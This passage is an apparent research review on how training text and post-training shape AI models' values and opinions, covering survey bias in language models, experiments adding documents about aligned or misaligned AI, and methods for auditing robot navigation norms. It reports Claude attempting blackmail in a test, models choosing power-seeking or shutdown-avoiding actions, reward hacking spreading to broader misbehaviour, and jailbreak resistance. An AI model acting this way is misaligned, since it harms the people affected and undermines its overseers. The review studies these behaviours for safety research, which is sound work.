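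Even so, the model's answers differed from the average American's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians surveyed chose the economy.

Telling the model to answer as a Russian made its answers more like Russians' overall, but sometimes produced a stereotype. For example, its probability of calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, whereas about 31% of Russians gave that answer. Asking in Russian, without naming the country, left the model's answers closer to Americans' than to Russians'.

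Later work has found similar limits. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one in which models gave Western European answers by default and naming a country improved the match for over 70% of countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of the scale, far from the real survey results. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 16 languages on 14 topics and found that the models' politically neutral point moves with the language of the prompt. But no language had a fixed lean, and two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another.

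### Sensitivity to wording and format

These results are meaningful only if a model would give much the same answers to a slightly different questionnaire. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

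Omitting an answer option can affect the results even more. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues later asked similar questions about 11 countries. The model ranked some countries above others when it had to favour one side, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available.

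The forced choices can still matter despite that result. A model that ranks applications for a limited number of grants can't answer "no preference" to all of them, so a lean that appears only when it has to choose could decide who gets the money. But the lean would count as an encoded value only if it stayed the same when the wording changed, and Khan and colleagues' other experiments give reason to doubt that it would. When they asked models to compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, the results changed significantly for three of the six cultural traits if the models had to give a reason before the rating.

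Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each question in many ways. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and a different answer order, and their conclusions held. Ceron and colleagues gave their models 72 versions of each political statement, including negated ones, and sampled 30 answers to each. Averaging over the versions cancels out a tendency to agree with any statement, because a model that agrees with both a statement and its negation scores near zero. But the average still depends on which versions the researchers thought of, and all of them ask for a reaction to a ready-made statement. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a model that leans one way in multiple-choice answers also does so when it writes freely, which is how most people use language models.

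Khan and colleagues say that their work does not make such surveys "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment, so that they can't pick the format with the most striking result. The models Khan's team tested are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to layout, but the shifts between languages in *Clash of Languages* suggest that the problem remains. A lean that appears across dozens of wordings deserves much more confidence than one from a single questionnaire.

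### From corpus to model

Ceron and colleagues compared the corpora with the models trained on them by calculating how strongly the documents and the models' answers supported or opposed each of the eight policy issues. The correlation between the two averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the OLMo 3 base model, which has had no post-training, the correlation with Dolma 3 was 0.92.

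Imitation would produce this result, but the test can't identify which text a model imitated. The four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If that figure holds for Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb, OLMo 3's answers must also correlate with RefinedWeb, another model's training data, at 0.77 or more. The test also covers only eight issues, which is very few. Pythia's correlation with its own corpus was 0.66, and the range of uncertainty included zero. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model.

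Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model pretrained on the C4 corpus, with questions such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model associated Jewish people with positive descriptions more often than it did Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This match suggests that the corpus may have influenced the model's answers, but the model had also been trained further on question answering, and Dodge and colleagues did not claim to have shown a causal link.

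Post-training makes the cause of a model's opinions especially hard to identify when the likely influences all favor the same opinions. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested was trained mostly on English text, and its post-training raters were mainly North American, though its written principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers resembled those of Americans, which could be due to the text, the raters or both.

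Comparing a model before and after post-training helps separate these influences. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's base models gave answers closest to those of politically moderate and lower-income Americans, while the post-trained models' answers were closer to those of liberal and higher-income Americans.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Change in similarity |
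|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The post-trained model was further from all four groups, but it had moved least from liberals and the rich. Part of the drop in similarity comes from the model's certainty. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, which lowers the score even when that answer is the most popular one. The groups it resembled most were similar to the workers who, according to OpenAI, had rated answers for an earlier model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. However, OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so post-training may not account for the whole change. A post-trained model from AI21 Labs still resembled the base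 models.

Ceron and colleagues could make a cleaner comparison with OLMo 3 because they could test the same model at successive stages. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, though more weakly. Durmus and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. These results suggest that post-training often strengthens an existing lean. Post-training may also erase differences between cultures. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports this effect after following a Llama 3.1 model from its base version through three stages of post-training and asking it to answer as survey respondents from 12 countries.

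Base models are hard to survey because they aren't trained to follow instructions, so many of their answers are invalid or inconsistent. A weak lean in a base model could mean that the writers of its training text disagreed, or that the model handles questionnaires badly. And because OLMo 3's post-training data lean the same way as its pretraining data, the direction of the finished model's lean doesn't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require at least two models trained identically except for their pretraining text.

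## Experiments that change only a language model's training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model that learns from text about badly behaved AI systems goes on to behave badly. They compared models that differed only in their pretraining text, which required training each one from scratch at a cost of about $35,000 per model.

There was already some reason to suspect that training text affects a model's behavior. Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail in a company test, and The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

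### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version was trained on ordinary text. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and documents that portray robots and other intelligent non-humans negatively. For the remaining versions, the team added synthetic documents to the ordinary text. Other language models wrote these documents, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and chooses either well or badly. They made up about 1% of the text in versions that included them throughout training.

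The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios that Claude wrote from articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each offers two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or otherwise get its own way. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents describe situations like those in the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, with about 2,800 documents per scenario for each kind of behaviour. The team generated none for the 1,503 scenarios based on textbooks.

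The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the team told each post-trained model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
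| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI added in the last 1% | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned AI added in the last 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Before post-training, documents about aligned AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The fall was almost as large on the textbook scenarios, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But those scenarios have the same two-option format and come from the same literature, so they differ only modestly from the training documents.

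Tice and colleagues also tried documents that looked less like the test, and these worked much less well. One set was old stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They think the main documents may have worked better mostly because they resembled the test. They also suggest that too much of a story's text is plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply a lesson from fiction to a high-stakes decision.

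Text about misaligned AI can make a model more likely to choose misaligned actions, but the evidence for this depends on when the team added the text. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The evidence comes from the late versions, whose rates of 67% and 74% are well above chance.

### What post-training left in place

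All the models then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The gap in misalignment rate between the ordinary model and the one with aligned documents throughout shrank from 36 points to about 25. Tice and colleagues then trained the models on about 730 million more tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and these rates stayed roughly the same.

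The result for the model trained on misaligned documents throughout is harder to explain. Before post-training it was slightly worse than the ordinary model, but afterwards it made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Models therefore do not simply become more like what their pretraining text describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, the model's rate of misaligned choices had also fallen near the start of midtraining, when the proportion of bad documents had not changed, and the team has no clear explanation for this. When the bad documents came only late in training, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

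The team also tested a similarly sized version of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, which had none of these added documents. Under the same instruction, it made misaligned choices in 13% of the article scenarios, and the older OLMo 2 did so in 8%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because both models had different training data and fuller post-training. Still, it means a developer can reach a low score on this test without adding documents about aligned AI.

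Average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly when the documents were added, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Accuracy on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55% in the model trained with aligned documents throughout. The team could afford only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that large developers now use, which could weaken or strengthen the documents' effect.

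### Early or late

Inserting the aligned documents only in the last 1% of training took about a tenth as much synthetic text as inserting them throughout, and worked about equally well after post-training. Developers can therefore adjust an existing model instead of training a new one from the start.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote a constitution, a statement of the principles an assistant should follow, and had another language model comment on web documents in the first person with those principles in mind. The comments averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about 10% of documents, half of which were harmful. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters each, one with the comments from the start of pretraining and the other with them only in the final stage. Both models learned to predict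 exactly the same text overall and then had identical post-training.

The team tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments did not target. In one, an AI discovers that researchers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must choose between reporting it and keeping the drug available to patients. The model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. The late model did about as well as a model with no comments. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two favoured learning and creativity. Late comments were enough, however, for resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model.

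The two results may be compatible. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* spelled out the kind of choice used in the test, and a model can perhaps learn that late in training. Shifting a model's general priorities may take longer. This explanation is a guess, since the projects also differ in model size, the form of the added text and post-training. The advantage of early comments was only about 4 points in a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters. If the advantage grows with scale, as Minder and colleagues expect, experiments on small models will underestimate it, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

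Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to introduce them depends on how the model generates text. They took harmful web pages, rewrote some to explain the danger, turned others into refusals, and introduced the results after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before post-training. A search method that drops continuations the model itself flags as unsafe worked best when the material was included from the beginning. Under ordinary generation, the least safe model was trained only on safe text, with none of the rewritten material, so discarding harmful pages did worse than rewriting them. A later start also means less rewritten text in total, so this design can't fully separate timing from quantity, whereas Minder and colleagues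 kept the quantity fixed.

### Compassion for animals

Most post-training includes examples about safety, which makes it hard to tell what earlier text contributed. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study animal welfare partly because ordinary post-training covers it little. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on about 3,000 synthetic documents.

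The documents read like institutional reports. They present attention to animal welfare as part of competent decision-making, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. They also claim that AI assistants with the usual training in helpfulness and honesty naturally come to care about other species. For comparison, a second copy of the model was trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, research and urban planning. Another language model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they offered less harmful alternatives.

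| Later ordinary training | Model with documents | Model with questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large effect at first, but their advantage over the questions and answers disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary examples, none chosen for animal content. This fits poorly with the paper's list of contributions, which describes the effect as surviving later training. At least part of the gap closed because the model trained on questions and answers improved during the ordinary training. The new examples may have helped it write better answers in general.

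That difference cannot be attributed solely to the use of documents rather than dialogue, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the answers contained 0.19 million. Both copies also started from a version of Llama that Meta had already post-trained, whereas developers normally do midtraining before post-training.

Some of the learned compassion extended to people, whom the documents never mentioned. On a separate 15-question test, the model showed more compassion towards humans than a control model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further ordinary training. Scores for power-seeking and resistance to jailbreaks did not change significantly. The documents taught compassion more effectively when they attributed it to AI systems than when they discussed welfare without mentioning AI. This fits the account by Marks and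 colleagues, in which post-training selects and refines a character the model has already learned, because a document about AI assistants is directly relevant to that character.

The model used to write the documents also mattered. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same template to generate sets of documents with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4-Fast. Models trained on these sets scored 46.7%, 38.4% and 37.3% respectively. But the grader was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so it may have given higher grades to a style that resembled its own. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet checked its grades against those of human experts.

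### Explaining the reasons first

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model spec midtraining*, a 2026 method from Li and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested driving in Aichi), trains a model on synthetic documents based on a developer's written specification of how the model should behave and why. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), this can shape how the model generalises from the alignment training that follows.

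For example, suppose that post-training includes dialogues in which the assistant declines to guess at a diagnosis. These dialogues fit both the rule "avoid medicine" and the rule "don't claim knowledge you lack". A model that has also learned from documents explaining the behaviour by the second rule might become more cautious about an obscure point of law. A model trained on the same dialogues, but with documents giving the first rule, might answer the legal question confidently. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar ambiguity, since several rewards can fit the same behaviour. Here the documents supply the assumption needed to choose between the rules.

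Anthropic likewise found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient. Its best methods were teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others and giving it a richer description of its character. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems improved its behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like these texts. This result is more encouraging than that of *Alignment Pretraining*, where fiction failed. Model size is one possible reason for the difference.

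Anthropic also describes training that lowered the measured rate of misaligned behaviour but made no difference on separate automated audits. A company that relied on the first measurement alone would have thought its model had improved. Any of these experiments in which the test resembles the added text could be misleading in the same way.

Findings differ on how long such effects last through later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites one study in which the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. In another study, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during post-training on reasoning, and midtraining brought no clear improvement in realistic conversations or tasks.

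### An artificial language with two acceptable answers

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, avoided the difficulty of judging moral answers by inventing a language in which each task has two equally acceptable answers. Each prompt is a sequence of steps. In one task, the standard answer expresses the last step and the alternative expresses the first.

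The team pretrained GPT-2-small from scratch on a mixture of standard and alternative answers. They then trained it to give the standard answer everywhere, as a stand-in for alignment. Finally, they retrained it to give the alternative answer for one task in one subject area, and measured how far the alternative spread to the same task in other areas. They varied the share of alternative answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% across runs.

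For the task that the model found easiest, the alternative answer spread to between 15% and 18% of cases in other areas, whatever the pretraining mixture. For the hardest task, changing the mixture raised the spread from about 7% to 15%. More effective retraining does not fully explain this rise, because the spread also grew from 20% to 37% of the change in the area the team had retrained.

Every model went through the same alignment stage, but the pretraining mixture still affected how it responded to a later push. An ordinary test after the alignment stage might miss this effect. The experiment controls the data more tightly than any of the others, but it is less realistic. GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards, and the two answers have no meaning that the model could connect with anything else, whereas a norm such as honesty appears in many kinds of text.

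### Lasting dispositions and later training

On one view, pretraining gives a model dispositions that later training only covers up. Minder and colleagues state the strongest version of this view, writing that post-training cannot install values the model did not learn in pretraining. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of their constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing article 21% as often as it would have after full post-training. The plain model never cited it, because its training contained no information about the article. The model with early comments also continued to outscore the plain model on the dilemmas when the team varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%.

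But the effect of pretraining depended heavily on later training. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the same reflective style as the comments. With ordinary answers, it mostly did not carry over to the assistant. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of every model, although those with early comments stayed ahead. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every 20 chemistry examples prevented most of this loss.

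The other view is that post-training dominates because it comes last and directly teaches an assistant how to answer. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that 88.3% of 20,000 stories from four current models contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara and the word "lighthouse". These words are uncommon in published fiction and in pretraining text. They do occur in preference data that all four models probably shared, though stories containing them are a minority even there. A small dataset can evidently influence a model more than a very large one, at least in its choice of character names.

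Post-training can also change a model's moral reasoning. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had seven scholars spend about a year preparing answers consistent with Islamic ethical and legal traditions, and added about 2,800 of them to a model's post-training. Experts who did not know which model was which preferred the new model's answers in 51.3% of their judgements on new questions and the old model's in 14.4%. This does not quite refute Minder and colleagues' claim that post-training can't install new values, because the model had presumably seen plenty of Islamic scholarship in pretraining. But a model trained on much of the public web would also have seen text about nearly any value a developer might want, so the claim matters little in practice.

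Much of post-training is imitation. Sencar and colleagues' model learned from the scholars' answers by supervised training, and further training on 5,400 pairs of preferred and rejected answers made no statistically significant difference. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked a small Llama model's stances on topics such as abortion and similarly found that supervised training set the stances and preference training barely changed them. The lighthouse stories suggest that preference data can matter more for style. The people who write the example answers may have more influence on a model's values than those who compare answers afterwards.

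The hardest results to reconcile are those of Tice and colleagues, whose effect survived post-training, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh, whose effect did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training, because they added their documents to a model that had already been through post-training. The amount of text may also explain the difference. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added 5 million tokens about animals, while Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text in the full version, roughly a thousand times as much, and 500 million in the late versions, a hundred times as much. A developer could separate the two explanations by adding 5 million, 50 million and 500 million tokens to three copies of the same base model, then giving each copy the same post-training.

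Training on many documents does not always have the intended effect. Models that learn *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task, sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent this by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training used about 56,000 documents, or some 200 million tokens, but did not stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Tice and colleagues also report that their aligned documents did not stop models from misbehaving broadly after training on narrowly unsafe examples.

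A disposition may also survive further training without showing up in the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made them misbehave more widely, and then on benign examples. Misbehaviour on standard questions fell as the number of benign examples increased, but it persisted even with the largest amount of benign data when the instructions described a coding assistant. The misbehaviour came from fine-tuning, not pretraining, but the experiment shows why a good score after post-training is weak evidence that an earlier tendency has gone.

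### A separate control for behaviour

Instead of fixing one set of values in the text, developers could train a model so that someone can choose its behaviour later. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, start from the observation that a model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. If f stands for the source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, then

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

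The last term is the model's estimate of the source given the text so far, so whoever writes the text can change it. Suppose an insult comes next in 20% of forum posts and in no encyclopaedia articles. If the model estimates a 10% chance that the source is a forum, the chance of an insult is 2%. A user who adds a few rude sentences might raise that estimate to 90%, and the chance of an insult to 18%. If the model instead receives the source as a separate input that the text cannot alter, and the operator sets it to "encyclopaedia", the chance of an insult stays at zero.

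Gao and colleagues did something similar with web addresses. Castillo and colleagues use much finer labels that describe features of the next passage, with 844 labels in their 3-billion-parameter model. A separate part of the network processes the labels, and the text cannot write to it. The team also spliced together passages from different documents during pretraining, so that the earlier text would be a poor predictor of the next passage and the model would learn to rely on the labels.

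The resulting model was easier to steer than Pythia, an open model of similar size, and resisted prompts designed to undo the steering. It was about as easy to steer as the stronger Qwen2.5-3B and much more robust, with less than 5% as much training text. Both models differed from it in data and training, so a comparison at 400 million parameters provides better-controlled evidence. In that comparison, the team kept the size and training recipe the same and varied whether the model had the separate channel. The version with the channel was again easier to steer and more robust.

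This experiment changes the model's design as well as its text, and it measures control over the output, not whether a value lasts. Environment selection still matters in such a model. When nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them from the text, so its default behaviour comes from the corpus. The labels come from features that another model learned from its own training data, and a norm that none of these features captures would be hard to set.

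### Added text and ordinary selection

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers wrote or rewrote text to produce a particular behaviour. The experiments show that selecting text can shape a model's values, but not how strongly a developer shapes them by accident when choosing websites or setting a quality filter. The experimental text can be much more concentrated than an ordinary corpus, which would not contain 2,800 documents about each of 2,671 dilemmas, with the AI making the right choice every time.

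Tice and colleagues came closest to ordinary selection when they removed text about AI from a model's pretraining data. The filtered model made misaligned choices less often than the unfiltered one, by 14 points before post-training and by 6 afterwards. But their blocklist was deliberately broad and flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, including much about science and the military. It caught, for example, a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. The team replaced the removed text with repeats of other documents, so the two models differ in more than their exposure to text about AI.

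An ordinary choice of news sources could still change how a corpus portrays AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12,924 English-language news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found the North American ones more cautionary. A developer who collects mostly North American news would include more warnings about AI without intending to. To measure the effect, researchers could replace one region's coverage with another's, in its natural quantity, and leave the rest of the corpus unchanged. The difference might be too small for current tests to detect. Tice and colleagues devoted 1% of all pretraining text to misaligned AI, a far larger change than switching newspapers, and the rate of misaligned choices before post-training rose by only 6 points.

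## Methods for auditing and correcting learned norms

The most direct way to find out where a learned norm came from is to change the training data and retrain the system. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but several checks that need less can show where it is worth doing.

### Auditing a robot trained in two places

The robot in the earlier example learned by behaviour cloning from place A, where people mostly pass on the right, and place B, where they mostly pass on the left. An auditor would start by listing the situations in which acceptable behaviour differs between places, such as passing someone in a corridor or deciding who goes first through a doorway. Stopping at the top of a staircase would not be on the list, because a robot that fails to stop there lacks a skill.

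The auditor then counts how often each situation occurs in the recordings from each place and compares what the demonstrators did. The counts below are invented.

| Situation | Recorded in A | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on meeting in a corridor | 900, of which 855 passed right (95%) | 100, of which 20 passed right (20%) |
| Blind corner | 54, of which 48 kept right (89%) | 6, of which 5 kept right (83%) |
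| Someone coming out of a doorway | 210, of which 189 waited (90%) | None |

In corridors, the counts from A and B conflict, and the formula for pooled data predicts that the robot will pass right 87.5% of the time in both places. At doorways, the recordings show no conflict only because there are no examples from B, so the robot will follow A's habit in B. At blind corners, the two places seem to agree, but six recordings are too few to be sure.

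Next, the auditor tests the trained policy on matched scenes, identical except for a local cue. The robot meets the same pedestrian in the same corridor, once with A's signs on the wall and once with B's. If it changes sides, it has learned to use the signs. If it passes right both times, it may be ignoring its location, or it may rely on a cue that the auditor did not change, such as the flooring. Mirroring every scene helps rule out that the robot is just avoiding an obstacle on the left, such as a plant pot.

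For a language model, the matched scenes are prompts that differ only in one detail, such as the name of a city. The auditor needs many wordings of each pair because, in opinion surveys of language models, changing the layout can shift the answers more than changing the country.

Finally, the auditor retrains the robot without the demonstrations from one place and measures the change. Leaving out B should raise the rate of passing right in corridors from 87.5% to 95%, and leaving out A should lower it to 20%. A much smaller change would suggest that the robot's habit comes from something other than the demonstrations, such as a written penalty.

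### Six recordings of a blind corner

Six is a realistic number. SCAND, the dataset of robots driven around a Texas campus, has only six recordings tagged as blind corners. If five of them kept right, the best estimate of the demonstrators' rate would be 83%, but the exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 99.6%. The lower end is the rate p at which five or more out of six would still happen 2.5% of the time:

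6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ = 0.025

The recordings would be consistent with people nearly always keeping right at blind corners, but also with people keeping left more often. Even if people kept right all six times, their true rate of keeping right could be as low as 54%.

An auditor needs about 55 recordings to estimate a rate of 83% to within 10 percentage points. If 80% of people keep right in one city and 60% do in another, the auditor needs about 80 recordings from each city for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who compares 20 situations at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one to appear different by chance.

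These calculations assume that the recordings are independent. Four people drove SCAND's robots, so six recordings could reflect the habits of one or two drivers at a single corner. Another 60 from the same drivers at the same corner would make the interval much narrower but reveal little about Austin. The auditor should count drivers and corners as well as recordings.

### Retraining without one contributor

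The result of leaving out one contributor can be hard to interpret. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested this method with simulated robots that several users corrected in turn. The users were programs with fixed preferences, so the researchers could rerun the whole process without one of them and see how the robot would have behaved.

Training uses random numbers, and rerunning it with different ones produced slightly different robots. The difference between a robot trained on all users and one trained without a given user was only 1.0 to 1.75 times this random variation. Pathak and Krishna needed 20 repetitions and paired comparisons to draw conclusions. A company that retrains its robot once with a site's recordings and once without them may mostly be measuring chance. It should repeat both runs and also test removing the same number of recordings at random,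 because a robot trained on less data may get worse at everything.

The order of training also matters. Pathak and Krishna deleted one user's corrections and trained on all the others in a single mixed pass, which produced the wrong robot even when no user's corrections depended on anyone else's. Retraining on the remaining sessions in their original order produced the right one, to within random variation.

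This worked only when users took full control of the robot to correct it. When users nudged it instead, for instance by moving its action 30% of the way towards their own choice, the recorded correction was still 70% the robot's own action. The removed user had helped to shape that action, and no method the researchers tried could recover the right robot. The same could happen if operators in B nudge a robot that learned in A. Deleting A's recordings would then leave some of A's habits in B's corrections.

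Removing one site at a time can also hide the influence of a norm that several sites share. Suppose three sites supply equal numbers of head-on meetings. People pass on the right 95% of the time at two American campuses and 20% of the time at a Japanese one, so the pooled rate is 70%. The rate falls to 57.5% without one American campus and to 20% without both. A robot that always takes its most probable action would therefore still pass on the right after either American campus is removed, but would pass on the left after both are. An auditor should therefore also test removing groups of sites that have the same norm.

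### Whose time the score counts

An audit also needs a measure of what changed. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *PopNavShift* how much can depend on the choice of measure. They ran three navigation methods through the same simulated sidewalks, crossings and bottlenecks, and varied only the pedestrians. In one comparison, they took 202 simulated people who were not in much of a hurry, gave each a deadline, and checked how often the ranking of two methods reversed.

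Rankings by the robot's travel time reversed in 8.6% of comparisons, compared with 22.4% for rankings by average pedestrian delay and 23.9% for rankings by delay to the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. A company that measured only its robot's travel time could easily conclude that it doesn't matter who is on the sidewalk.

The averages over all the simulated populations show why pedestrians might object to that measure.

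| Navigation method | Robot's travel time | Average pedestrian delay | Delay to worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts late | 22.9 s | 1.25 s | 5.13 s |
| Pulls aside early and waits | 28.4 s | 1.06 s | 4.42 s |
| Shares the adjustment with the pedestrian | 24.2 s | 0.65 s | 2.80 s |

The robot that reacts late has the best travel time, but it delays pedestrians almost twice as long as the robot that shares the adjustment. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing whose time counts. Judging the robots by how polite they seem is also unreliable. When pedestrians had deadlines, the robot that pulled aside delayed them more than it did without deadlines, while the other two delayed them less.

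None of the three methods learned from demonstrations, so the experiment shows how to test a robot rather than what a robot copies. The pedestrians were also several steps removed from real people. The researchers used a language model to predict how invented people, given in synthetic descriptions, would react to a robot, then converted its answers into walking speeds, distances and other quantities with a formula they had set by hand. The size of the effect depends on these choices. With a different model of how pedestrians move, reversals by average delay rose from 10.5% to 35.2% in a smaller set of scenes. Under both models, however, rankings by pedestrian delay were much less stable than rankings by travel time.

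### Tracing a robot's action to its demonstrations

Retraining for every site and situation would take far too long for most projects, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result. An influence function estimates how the trained policy would change if one demonstration counted slightly more. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use this version for robots:

influence = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

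Here a′ is the action the auditor wants to explain, such as passing right, and s′ is the situation in which the robot took it. The first gradient, ∇log π(a′ | s′), gives the changes to the network that would make the action more likely. The second, ∇ℓ(s, a), gives the changes that would make the network worse at predicting a recorded action a in situation s. H, the curvature of the training loss, accounts for how sharply each change would raise the loss across all the training data. A positive result means giving the recording more weight would make the robot more likely to pass right.

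Agia and colleagues combine these numbers with the robot's successes and failures to find the demonstrations that help it complete a task. They point out that the formula alone shows only which recordings led to an action, not whether the action was good. This is an advantage for auditing norms, because an auditor can trace a habit such as passing on the left even though it doesn't count as a failure.

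In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin and one third picked it up, and the trained robot always slid it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the robot failed every time. They used influence scores to choose which demonstrations to keep and retrained the robot, which then picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

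In another task, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. The background colour happened to correlate with one of the two motions, and the robot often followed the colour. Curation raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, but the improvements are large. They suggest a way to look for false local cues, as long as following them makes the robot fail.

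In the simplest version of *datamodels*, researchers train many policies on random subsets of the data and record how each performs. They then fit a score to every demonstration so that the scores in a subset add up to the performance of the policy trained on it. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to robots. It measured performance by the error in predicting a few held-out demonstrations of the target task instead of by real trials, and it estimated the scores for larger policies from gradients. Even so, calculating the scores takes several times as much compute as training a policy on all the data.

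Scores for groups of examples were less noisy than scores for single examples. In a norm audit, the natural groups are sites and drivers. But adding up scores cannot capture the combined effect of the two American campuses, because removing both has a much larger effect than the two separate removals suggest. Dass and colleagues also found that the most helpful and most harmful recordings tended to look alike, often coming from the same robot or dataset, so an auditor who just watches the videos may not be able to tell them apart.

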